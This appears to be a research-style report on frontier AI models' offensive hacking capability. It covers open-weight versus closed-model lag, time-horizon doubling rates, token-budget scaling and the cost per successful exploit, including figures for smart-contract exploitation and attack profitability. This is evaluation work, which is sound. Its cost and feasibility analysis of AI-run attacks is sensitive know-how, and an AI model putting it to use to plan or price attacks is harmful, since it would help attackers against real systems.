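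In July 2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten in 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI calculates the lag by finding an older closed model with similar scores and comparing the release dates. The strongest open-weight model in July, GLM-5.2, was released in June. It performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

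DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, showed the same difference more strongly. It matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best cyber models even at release. Open-weight models had caught up more on separate skills than on long attacks. AISI puts less weight on the range results because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also notes that a model could stall either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

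When the models in that comparison came out, open-weight developers had not yet matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI did not know whether they would, but early signs were poor. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the frontier on The Last Ones. It also reports that on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of any of the 41 targets, while the most capable models succeeded on 20 on average.

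Moonshot's next model closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, covers three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and released its weights in November. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as slightly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model had now repeated the jump that Mythos Preview made in the spring.

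One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine has real-time antivirus software, and the designers disabled the weaker ways of logging in. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models are equally good, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also found similar performance on the other new ranges, which makes the claim more convincing.

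The two models also ran under similar conditions. In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) reports that AISI used the same scaffold for both and disabled Mythos 5's safeguards. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it, and the model did not refuse any task. Each successful run cost about $42.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported in October that Moonshot said it had tried to make the model worse at hacking by removing hacking data before releasing the weights. If the version AISI tested had also gone through this process, its results suggest that much of the skill needed for these attacks comes from general ability in areas such as programming and planning. They could also mean that Moonshot did not remove much of the data.

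Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy. Only OpenAI's models have so far, and AISI has not yet published results for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2. AISI thinks open-weight models' lag behind the frontier has broadly held since July. The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same, because a model five months behind misses more progress when the frontier is moving faster.

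## How fast is the length of cyber tasks growing, and has growth sped up?

Since 2024, the length of cyber tasks that the best AI models can complete has doubled about every five or six months. AISI and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, found similar rates using different sets of tasks. Growth before 2024 was probably slower. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than AISI's trend predicted. Later models have scored higher still on Epoch AI's combined cyber index, so the jump seems to have lasted, but there is too little data to tell whether the doubling time has also shortened.

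Unlike an ordinary score, which can't go above 100%, task length has no upper limit, so evaluators can keep tracking progress as long as they can find longer tasks.

### From human times to a doubling time

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, warns against reading a horizon as the time an agent can work unattended. A model with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes, or run for a day and fail.

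METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and others have applied it to hacking. Evaluators collect tasks of very different lengths and work out how long each would take an expert, by timing people or asking experts for estimates. The model then attempts every task.

Next, the evaluators fit a curve to the results. They normally use a logistic curve, in which the chance of success p depends on the logarithm of the task's length:

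p = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^s)

L is the task's length in human time, H is the model's 50% horizon, and s is the steepness of the curve. This is the earlier formula for why scores flatten near 100%, with the logarithm of H as the model's ability and the logarithm of L as the task's difficulty. A computer finds the values of H and s that best match the model's successes and failures.

Suppose H is three hours and s is 1. The odds of success then halve whenever the task gets twice as long.

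| Length of task for an expert | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 9.5 minutes | 95% |
| 20 minutes | 90% |
| 45 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 50% |
| 12 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon of this model is 45 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon, H, divided by 4^(1/s), where s is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon with a steeper curve (s = 2) and a sixteenth of it with a flatter one (s = 0.5).

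In some real data, success rates fall even more slowly as tasks get longer. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) describes an MIT study of text-based tasks from many occupations. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take a person a week and 70% of the time on tasks that take an hour.

The two horizons in the MIT study also grew at different rates. Over the previous 15 months, the 50% horizon had risen from three or four hours to a week, doubling about every four months if a week means 40 working hours. The 70% horizon had risen from a minute to an hour, doubling every two and a half months. The doubling time can therefore depend on the success rate used. This may matter less for cyber tasks, because AISI's November 2025 estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80%.

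To measure growth, evaluators plot the horizons of the best models of each period against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t / D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time in months. If D is 6, a horizon of 30 minutes grows to an hour after six months and to two hours after a year. On a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

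According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon in Lyptus Research's results rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is about eight and a half doublings, or one every nine or ten months.

### What the studies found

The table shows the main estimates. The METR row is AISI's calculation from METR's data on software tasks, included for comparison.

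| Study | Success rate | Models from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, long trend | 50% | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, recent trend | 50% | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | up to autumn 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
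| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | late 2024 to early 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks | 80% | late 2024 to early 2026 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) gave the earliest estimate. Sean Peters, a software engineer, paid for the study himself and described it as a rough research note. The study combined 552 tasks from five sets. Almost two-thirds were terminal commands that an expert could work out in four minutes or less, and all the long tasks were capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Each model tried each task once. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks.

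Part of that gap probably comes from the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The only long tasks with measured times were the Cybench puzzles, and the teams that set those times were among the best in the world. A puzzle that took them ten minutes might take an ordinary professional an hour. Peters used the Cybench times as a guide when estimating times for the other CTFs with help from an AI model, and later agreed that relying on such fast times could be a significant reason for the short horizons.

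In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters announced a larger study with Jack Payne to correct these weaknesses. They planned to add real software flaws, run each task several times and pay a security expert to estimate task lengths. Peters says in a comment on the grant page *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the founding of Lyptus Research.

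Lyptus's study, published in spring 2026, has 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals helped set the human times. Clark quotes 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both above the long and the recent trend lines. GLM-5, the most recent open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the closed models. That equals the recent doubling time, so GLM-5 could do tasks about half as long as a closed model on the trend line could.

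The 6-minute and three-hour results shouldn't be plotted as one trend. Together they would imply that the horizon grew about thirtyfold in eight to ten months, doubling every two months or less. Most of that apparent growth must come from the new tasks, new human times and larger budgets, because neither study found a rate nearly that fast in its own data.

The two studies also disagree about the doubling time since 2019, which is 5 months in one and 9.8 months in Lyptus's. They differ mostly because of GPT-2. A doubling every 5 months, ending at 6 minutes in mid-2025, puts GPT-2's horizon in 2019 at around three-hundredths of a second. Lyptus put it at 30 seconds, about a thousand times longer. No human task takes three-hundredths of a second, so the early part of the 5-month trend is weak evidence about hacking ability. Lyptus's long trend is more believable, although it too depends on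 very few old models.

AISI bases its estimates on its own suite of short hacking tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). To make models from different years comparable, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens per task. With that limit, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

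The most useful comparison is between Lyptus's recent trend and AISI's February estimate, whose doubling times differ by only a month. AISI wrote and timed its own tasks, while Lyptus drew mainly on public benchmarks, and the two used different success rates. Peters's doubling time of 5 months adds less support than it seems to, because the Lyptus study grew out of Peters's work and reused its five sets of tasks.

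The software figure of 4.2 months is also close. Hacking and software engineering draw on many of the same skills, so the similar trend in software suggests that the cyber trend isn't just a result of which tasks AISI or Lyptus chose.

### Did growth speed up before April 2026?

Lyptus's two doubling times imply that growth was much slower before 2024. If the horizon doubled every 5.7 months to reach three hours, it was less than ten minutes at the start of 2024. Growing to that length from GPT-2's 30 seconds took at most about four doublings in more than four years, or roughly one a year.

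This comparison depends on three old models: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The study includes no model from 2023, so it can't show when growth sped up. Peters had wanted to include GPT-4 in the first study, but OpenAI no longer offered it to the public.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November to 4.7 months in February. AISI describes this as an acceleration, and several strong models came out that winter. A later starting point may explain some of the change, because the February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before they answer) appeared. If the November estimate included older models, it averaged fast recent growth with slower earlier growth.

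In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) raise a more basic problem with the standard method, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The two statisticians tested this on METR's software data, with 228 tasks and 26 models, by fitting a curve that could bend wherever the results required it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well.

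So a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take a much larger gain. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same on a horizon chart. When the best models pass through the range where small gains are enough, the chart shows a burst of growth even if their ability is improving steadily.

This could have affected the cyber estimates. Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes is in the middle of the easy stretch, and Lyptus's recent trend line also starts there. Nobody has shown that cyber tasks have the same flat range, but if they do, it could plausibly explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2025. It can't explain how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded in April 2026 on tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

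### How reliable are the doubling times?

The most serious weakness is a shortage of long tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

A perfect result on six tasks is weak evidence of where a model's limit is. If Mythos Preview could solve 80% of tasks of this length, it would have about a 26% chance of solving all six chosen at random. If it could solve 99% of them, the chance would be 94%. In the first case, its 80% horizon would be around ten hours, while in the second it would be far beyond the longest task in the suite. AISI therefore gives both models very wide upper error bars.

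METR's software tasks have a similar limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's practice of leaving models out of the trend line once their 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive if people have to do them first. Timing three experts on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours would mean paying for 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a full-time employee works in a year.

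The human times are a second source of error. AISI timed people on a little over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Even the six longest tasks have only a few timed attempts.

Some of these errors don't affect the doubling time. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the trend line would have the same slope. The doubling time changes if the estimates are off by a larger factor for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose a horizon appears to rise from 10 minutes to 160 in 20 months, a doubling every 5 months. If the 10-minute estimate is right but the 160-minute tasks really take an expert 80 minutes, the horizon doubled only three times, and the doubling time is 6.7 months.

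Human time, like other human judgements of difficulty, is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. On FrontierCyber, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better as the labels got harder, solving 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, but more of the Hard ones (39%) than the Medium ones (30%). A curve that assumes success falls steadily as difficulty rises would fit either set of results badly, and its 50% point would mean very little.

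Each trend line is also based on only a few models. AISI checked how much this mattered by refitting the curve with one model left out at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. No single model is therefore responsible for the result, and a return to 8 months looks unlikely for that period. However, this check cannot detect errors that affect all the models, such as poor time estimates for the long tasks.

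Two other problems probably bias the growth estimates in opposite directions. Many of Lyptus's tasks are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of the solutions, which would exaggerate growth. In the first study, Peters also found models searching the web for published answers and had to restrict their network access. But fixed token limits hold back recent models more than older ones, so both AISI and Lyptus think their horizons understate what the newest models can do.

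Given these uncertainties, four to six months is a reasonable summary of the doubling time from 2024 to early 2026. The difference between 4.7 and 5.7 months is too small to interpret.

### Epoch AI's index as a second measure

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI measures progress without using human times. It combines the roughly fifteen benchmarks that Epoch AI collected into a single scale. Each model gets one number for its ability, A. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, B, and a slope, k, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

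score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

The method fits all these numbers at once so that the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. No model needs to have taken every test, as long as enough models have taken more than one.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 157 would be expected to score 35%, a model at 165 would score 73%, and one at 171 would score 90%. Unlike hours of expert work, the points have no meaning outside the index, but on any one benchmark, equal gains in points raise the odds of success by the same proportion.

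The index can also combine benchmarks with different scoring rules, as long as each benchmark's rule stays the same. For example, Anthropic's SCONE-Bench has 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and it allows models eight attempts at each. The extra attempts make the benchmark easier, so the index assigns it a lower difficulty. When OpenAI rebuilt its CTF set-up, Epoch AI treated the old and new versions as two benchmarks.

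Cyber-ECI is only partly independent of the time-horizon studies because it includes AISI's hacking tasks and Lyptus's results on two sets of simple tasks. It also assumes that one number can describe a model's cyber ability. Most of its benchmarks test exploit development, so that number is a weaker measure of how well a model finds new flaws or defends systems.

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the two April models with the index's linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), meaning the trend would not reach its score until around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably above the trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is very uncertain.

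If horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, a model with a 7-month lead could do tasks 2.8 times as long as expected for its release date. The two ends of the interval correspond to tasks 1.6 and 6.8 times as long.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its results on AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, in addition to its gains on ExploitGym and ExploitBench. On SCONE-Bench, it exploited every contract that Anthropic tested. The lead became obvious only when ExploitGym and ExploitBench came out, because both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

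The 7-month lead applies to the stronger of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints. Anthropic gave that checkpoint in April to the organisations it invited to secure their software. The early checkpoint was only about as good as GPT-5.5, so people who called Mythos Preview equal to GPT-5.5 were often right about the version they had seen.

### Did spring 2026 bring a one-off jump or a faster trend?

After testing both models, AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one. In July it described their results as some of the largest jumps it had seen since testing began. None of the doubling times in the table include Mythos Preview. When AISI added it to METR's data on software tasks, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4.

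Cyber-ECI has newer results. If Mythos Preview had only brought forward progress that was coming anyway, the best score should have stayed near its level until the old line caught up, in about November. It didn't. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores as of 23 October:

| Model | Release | Cyber-ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
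| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

Two models from different companies scored 6 points higher than Mythos Preview before the old trend line was due to reach Mythos Preview's score, so the jump is unlikely to be temporary. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests, which leaves some room for error.

A rough calculation slightly favours the explanation that the frontier stayed ahead of the old trend by jumping once and then continuing at the old speed, rather than by improving faster. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month, 3 points apart on the index and about 4 months apart on the old trend, so a month of the old trend was worth a little under 1 point. From April to October, the best score rose 6 points, or about 1 point a month. That is almost the same speed, given how uncertain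 the two models' leads over the old trend are.

Irregular's tests suggest faster growth. Between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in the autumn, the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% to 59%, which multiplies the odds of success by 3.9. If the odds halve each time task length doubles, that equals about two doublings of task length in less than four months.

But comparing these two models probably overstates how fast the frontier moved. GPT-5.6 Sol does not seem to have been the best cyber model available in July, because Mythos 5 had scored 36.7% on a version of the same test in June. The number of doublings also depends on the steepness of the curve, which nobody has measured for CyScenarioBench. With a steepness of 2, the same gain would be only one doubling.

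In December, AISI described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", based on the two Astra models' success on its hardest range. A pass-or-fail result can show that models have improved, but it can't be used to calculate a doubling time for task length.

Half a year is also a short time for detecting a change in the growth rate. If the doubling time had fallen from 4.7 months to 3.5 in April, the horizon would have grown 3.3 times by October instead of 2.4 times. That difference, a factor of less than 1.4, is much smaller than the uncertainty about Mythos Preview's horizon. After a full year the factor would be 1.8, but evaluators would still need longer tasks to measure it.

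## How much of the rise comes from spending more computing power?

Part of the rise in cyber scores comes from letting models use more computing power on each attempt, but probably less than half. On the cyber range The Last Ones, more computing power accounts for roughly 30% of the increase in completed steps between GPT-4o in 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and better models account for the rest.

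Inference scaling means improving a model's performance by using more computing power when it runs, rather than during training. In cyber tests, the extra tokens mostly let a model read more files, run more commands and recover from mistakes.

### The argument that gains are bought

If newer models also get larger computing budgets, they may be improving less than the charts suggest, and rising costs should eventually stop the trend. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, makes this case about AI in general in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

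In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord looked at how training models to reason raised their scores on three benchmarks, none of them about hacking. Longer answers accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains, and the rest appeared even when answers stayed the same length. Ord concludes that the improvement at a fixed length is too small to drive AI progress.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of doing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human time. If the horizon and the task cost both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the task cost grows faster than the horizon, the horizon trend shows what is possible but not what is affordable, which Ord compares to Formula 1 racing.

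Using METR's data on software tasks, Ord estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's older o3 model cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

Ord called this moderate evidence because it covered few models and used estimated prices for OpenAI's models. The method also probably overstates costs. It divides the spending limit per task by the model's horizon, but a high limit raises the horizon partly by letting the model finish much longer tasks. A typical task at the horizon may cost far less than the limit.

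The blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) makes a similar objection about hacking. When Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, the post calculated that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably.

### What a larger budget adds

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private tasks, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Models released in November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

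Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each worth about 5.4 points. Another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that people misread a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis as steady progress, when the computing power needed for each further gain is growing exponentially.

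Larger token budgets also help on long attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill to get these gains.

Lyptus Research found an even larger effect. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a budget of 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, that increase equals ten months of progress.

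Part of that gain may be luck, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds even with the same budget, and Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of the study. If attempts were independent and the success curve had a steepness of 1, retrying alone would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 7.5 hours. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Rerunning every task with 10 million tokens would show how much of the gain was luck.

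Even at face value, the Lyptus result gives only limited support to Ord's worry about hourly costs. Longer tasks need more tokens, just as they take people more hours. The token budget rose fivefold, but the budget per hour of human work rose only by about half, from 0.65 million to 0.95 million.

Some models gain little from more spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested several models on Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then recalculated the scores as if the limit had been $0.80. The higher limit added 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which had already solved most of the puzzles for less than $0.80.

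Kassianik and colleagues also tested defensive work, in which models answered questions about recorded attacks. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Finding the right records early mattered more than searching for longer. AISI warns that its own results may not apply outside hacking, and notes that very large budgets seemed to help less in METR's software tests.

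### What newer models gain on the same budget

Results for The Last Ones make it possible to separate a larger budget from a better model:

| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps out of 32 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 8.1 steps from better models |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | about 6 steps from a larger budget |
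| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | about 6 steps from a better model |

The larger budget accounts for about 6 of the 20 extra steps. This split is approximate, partly because it depends on whether the better model or the larger budget is counted first. AISI tested GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, and a model that weak might have gained almost nothing from 100 million. Those 6 steps may therefore require both a large budget and a model good enough to use it.

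AISI's chart compares models at the same number of tokens, so larger budgets cannot explain the gaps between them. Comparisons across test levels are riskier because in April, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its technical non-expert and apprentice tasks but 50 million on its practitioner and expert tasks. That 20-fold difference probably explains part of the apparent leap from the apprentice scores of 2025 to the practitioner scores of 2026. The expert-level results from April don't have this problem, because every model had the same 50 million tokens.

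AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps larger allowances from inflating its time-horizon trend, but it can limit newer models more than older ones. An older model that stops making progress after a million tokens is unaffected by the cap, while a newer one may still be making progress when it reaches 2.5 million. AISI accepts this because, without the cap, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate their time horizons.

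*Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes a July 2026 AISI analysis that found the trend in horizons about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens per task than with a cap of 2.5 million. If horizons double every 4.7 months under the lower cap, they would double about every 2.9 months under the higher one, growing 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. More than 60% of the steeper trend's slope would therefore remain even if models were limited to the lower cap.

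But a fixed cap does not guarantee fixed spending, because newer models may use more of their allowance than older ones did, and companies charge different prices per token. Limits in dollars avoid both problems. With $0.80 per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved 91.5% of the Cybench puzzles that Kassianik and colleagues used, while Opus 4.8 solved 74.4% with up to $2.10. The choice of model mattered more than the extra money, although the two models were released too close together to show a trend over time.

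### How much do scaffolds contribute?

A better scaffold can have the same effect as a much larger budget. AISI's best scaffold in 2025 saved enough tokens to have about the same effect as an eightfold increase in the budget.

The benefit of a large budget also depends on the scaffold. A long attack produces far more text than a model can read at once, so AISI and Irregular used scaffolds that condense the earlier record and let the model keep working. Without this, much of the larger budget might have been useless.

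AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But it used the same type of scaffold for old and new models, and the new ones gained more from extra tokens, so the scaffold can't be the whole explanation. AISI also used a simple scaffold to measure its time-horizon trend, so better scaffolds are unlikely to have caused that rise.

Other benchmarks make it harder to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gave every model the same limits: two hours per task, with 150 steps for attacks on websites and 500 for attacks inside a network. But GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, so a gap between their scores could come from either the model or the scaffold. No published study divides the whole rise since 2023 between the two.

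### What does a success cost?

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one of its challenges, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved.

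AISI's example shows how the budget affects this measure:

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Most tokens needed per success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | 40 million |
| 50 million tokens | 30% | 167 million |

These figures are upper limits, because a successful run can stop early. If failed runs use their whole budget, each success takes on average between 38 and 40 million tokens with the small budget and between 117 and 167 million with the large one. The large budget makes each attempt six times as likely to succeed, but each success takes roughly three to four times as many tokens.

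A buyer might therefore do better with many short attempts than with one long one. Twenty-five attempts of 2 million tokens each cost no more than one of 50 million. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the buyer would have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But the 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. Retrying would then not help, and the long attempt would be the better choice.

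AISI and Irregular found that, on difficult tasks, the cost per success fell and then rose as budgets grew. Very small budgets produce hardly any successes, and very large ones mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. On another of Irregular's challenges, the average run cost $40.18, but the average successful run cost only $7.15. Including failed runs, each success cost $965, and stopping unpromising runs sooner might have reduced that considerably.

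Low cost per success matters most to attackers who can try many targets and don't mind failing, and least to those who get only one chance. The blog post *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* argues that spending more tokens works most reliably when models can search for a solution offline and check it automatically, as in exploit development. It works less reliably inside someone else's network, where one wrong action can end the attack.

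A trend line should keep the budget constant or show several budgets separately. Raising the success rate from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds of success by about 8. An evaluator who raised the budget between two releases could report a gain more than twice as large as GPT-6 Astra's over GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, even if the model had not changed.

### Will costs stop the rise?

Most cyber test runs are still cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At Ord's rate for an engineer, $60 would pay for half an hour of work. Irregular's most expensive challenges cost nearly $100 per run.

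The claim that a human would be cheaper than Mythos Preview depends on the price of a run. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses an estimate of $12,500 per attempt at The Last Ones. The estimate assumes all 100 million tokens cost as much as the text the model writes, but most of those tokens are text the model reads, which is much cheaper. AISI later reported a cost of about $85 for a run of this size with an Opus 4-series model.

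Mythos Preview finished 3 of its first 10 runs. At $12,500 a run, a finished attack would cost about $42,000, far more than the $2,400 for 20 hours of expert work at $120 an hour. At $85 a run, the price for Opus, it would cost about $280. Even if Mythos Preview cost five times as much to run as Opus, a finished attack would cost about $1,400, still less than the expert, though the expert would probably be more reliable.

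The computing power needed for a given result also tends to fall. Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how many tokens four generations of Claude models needed to exploit flawed smart contracts. The median number of tokens fell by 70.2%, so the same amount of computing power produced about 3.4 times as many successful exploits as six months earlier.

Such savings can determine whether an attack is profitable. In the same project, GPT-5 scanned 2,849 recently deployed contracts in a simulation for $3,476 and found two with exploitable flaws. On average, each flawed contract cost $1,738 to find and would have brought in $1,847. The profit was only $109 per contract, so a modest fall in the cost of scanning would have multiplied it.

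Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, it fell about threefold in eight months. Ord's cost analysis could not show this decline because it included only models that were the best available at release. But Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

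If cyber work followed the same price trend, a buyer could afford the equivalent of 2.3 to 3.3 more doublings of the token budget each year without spending more. At 5.4 points per doubling, as in AISI's example, that would add about 12 to 18 percentage points a year until the score neared its ceiling. Costs limit how far anyone can raise scores by spending more, but that limit rises as prices fall.

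## What are the arguments that AI is hitting a wall, and how have they fared?

Critics have argued since 2022 that AI is close to hitting a wall, but general measures of AI ability have kept rising along with the cyber scores. The critics were partly right about pretraining, which hardly improved at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025. Other kinds of training kept OpenAI's models improving during those years, and in 2026 its pretraining improved quickly again. The argument that has held up best is that AI has improved most at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as hacking, programming and mathematics.

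### The prediction that scaling would run out

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus popularized the phrase "hitting a wall" with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay in Nautilus. AI companies were then betting on scaling, which means training larger models on more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that language models improved in a regular pattern as they grew, which they described as a set of scaling laws.

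Marcus replied that these laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever". The laws described how well a model predicts the next word, which Marcus did not accept as a measure of understanding. He also argued that larger models were making less progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, so the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". In one test, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

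In the essay, Marcus recommended combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program follows explicit rules, as ordinary software does. As evidence, he cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played. A program built only on symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of three to one.

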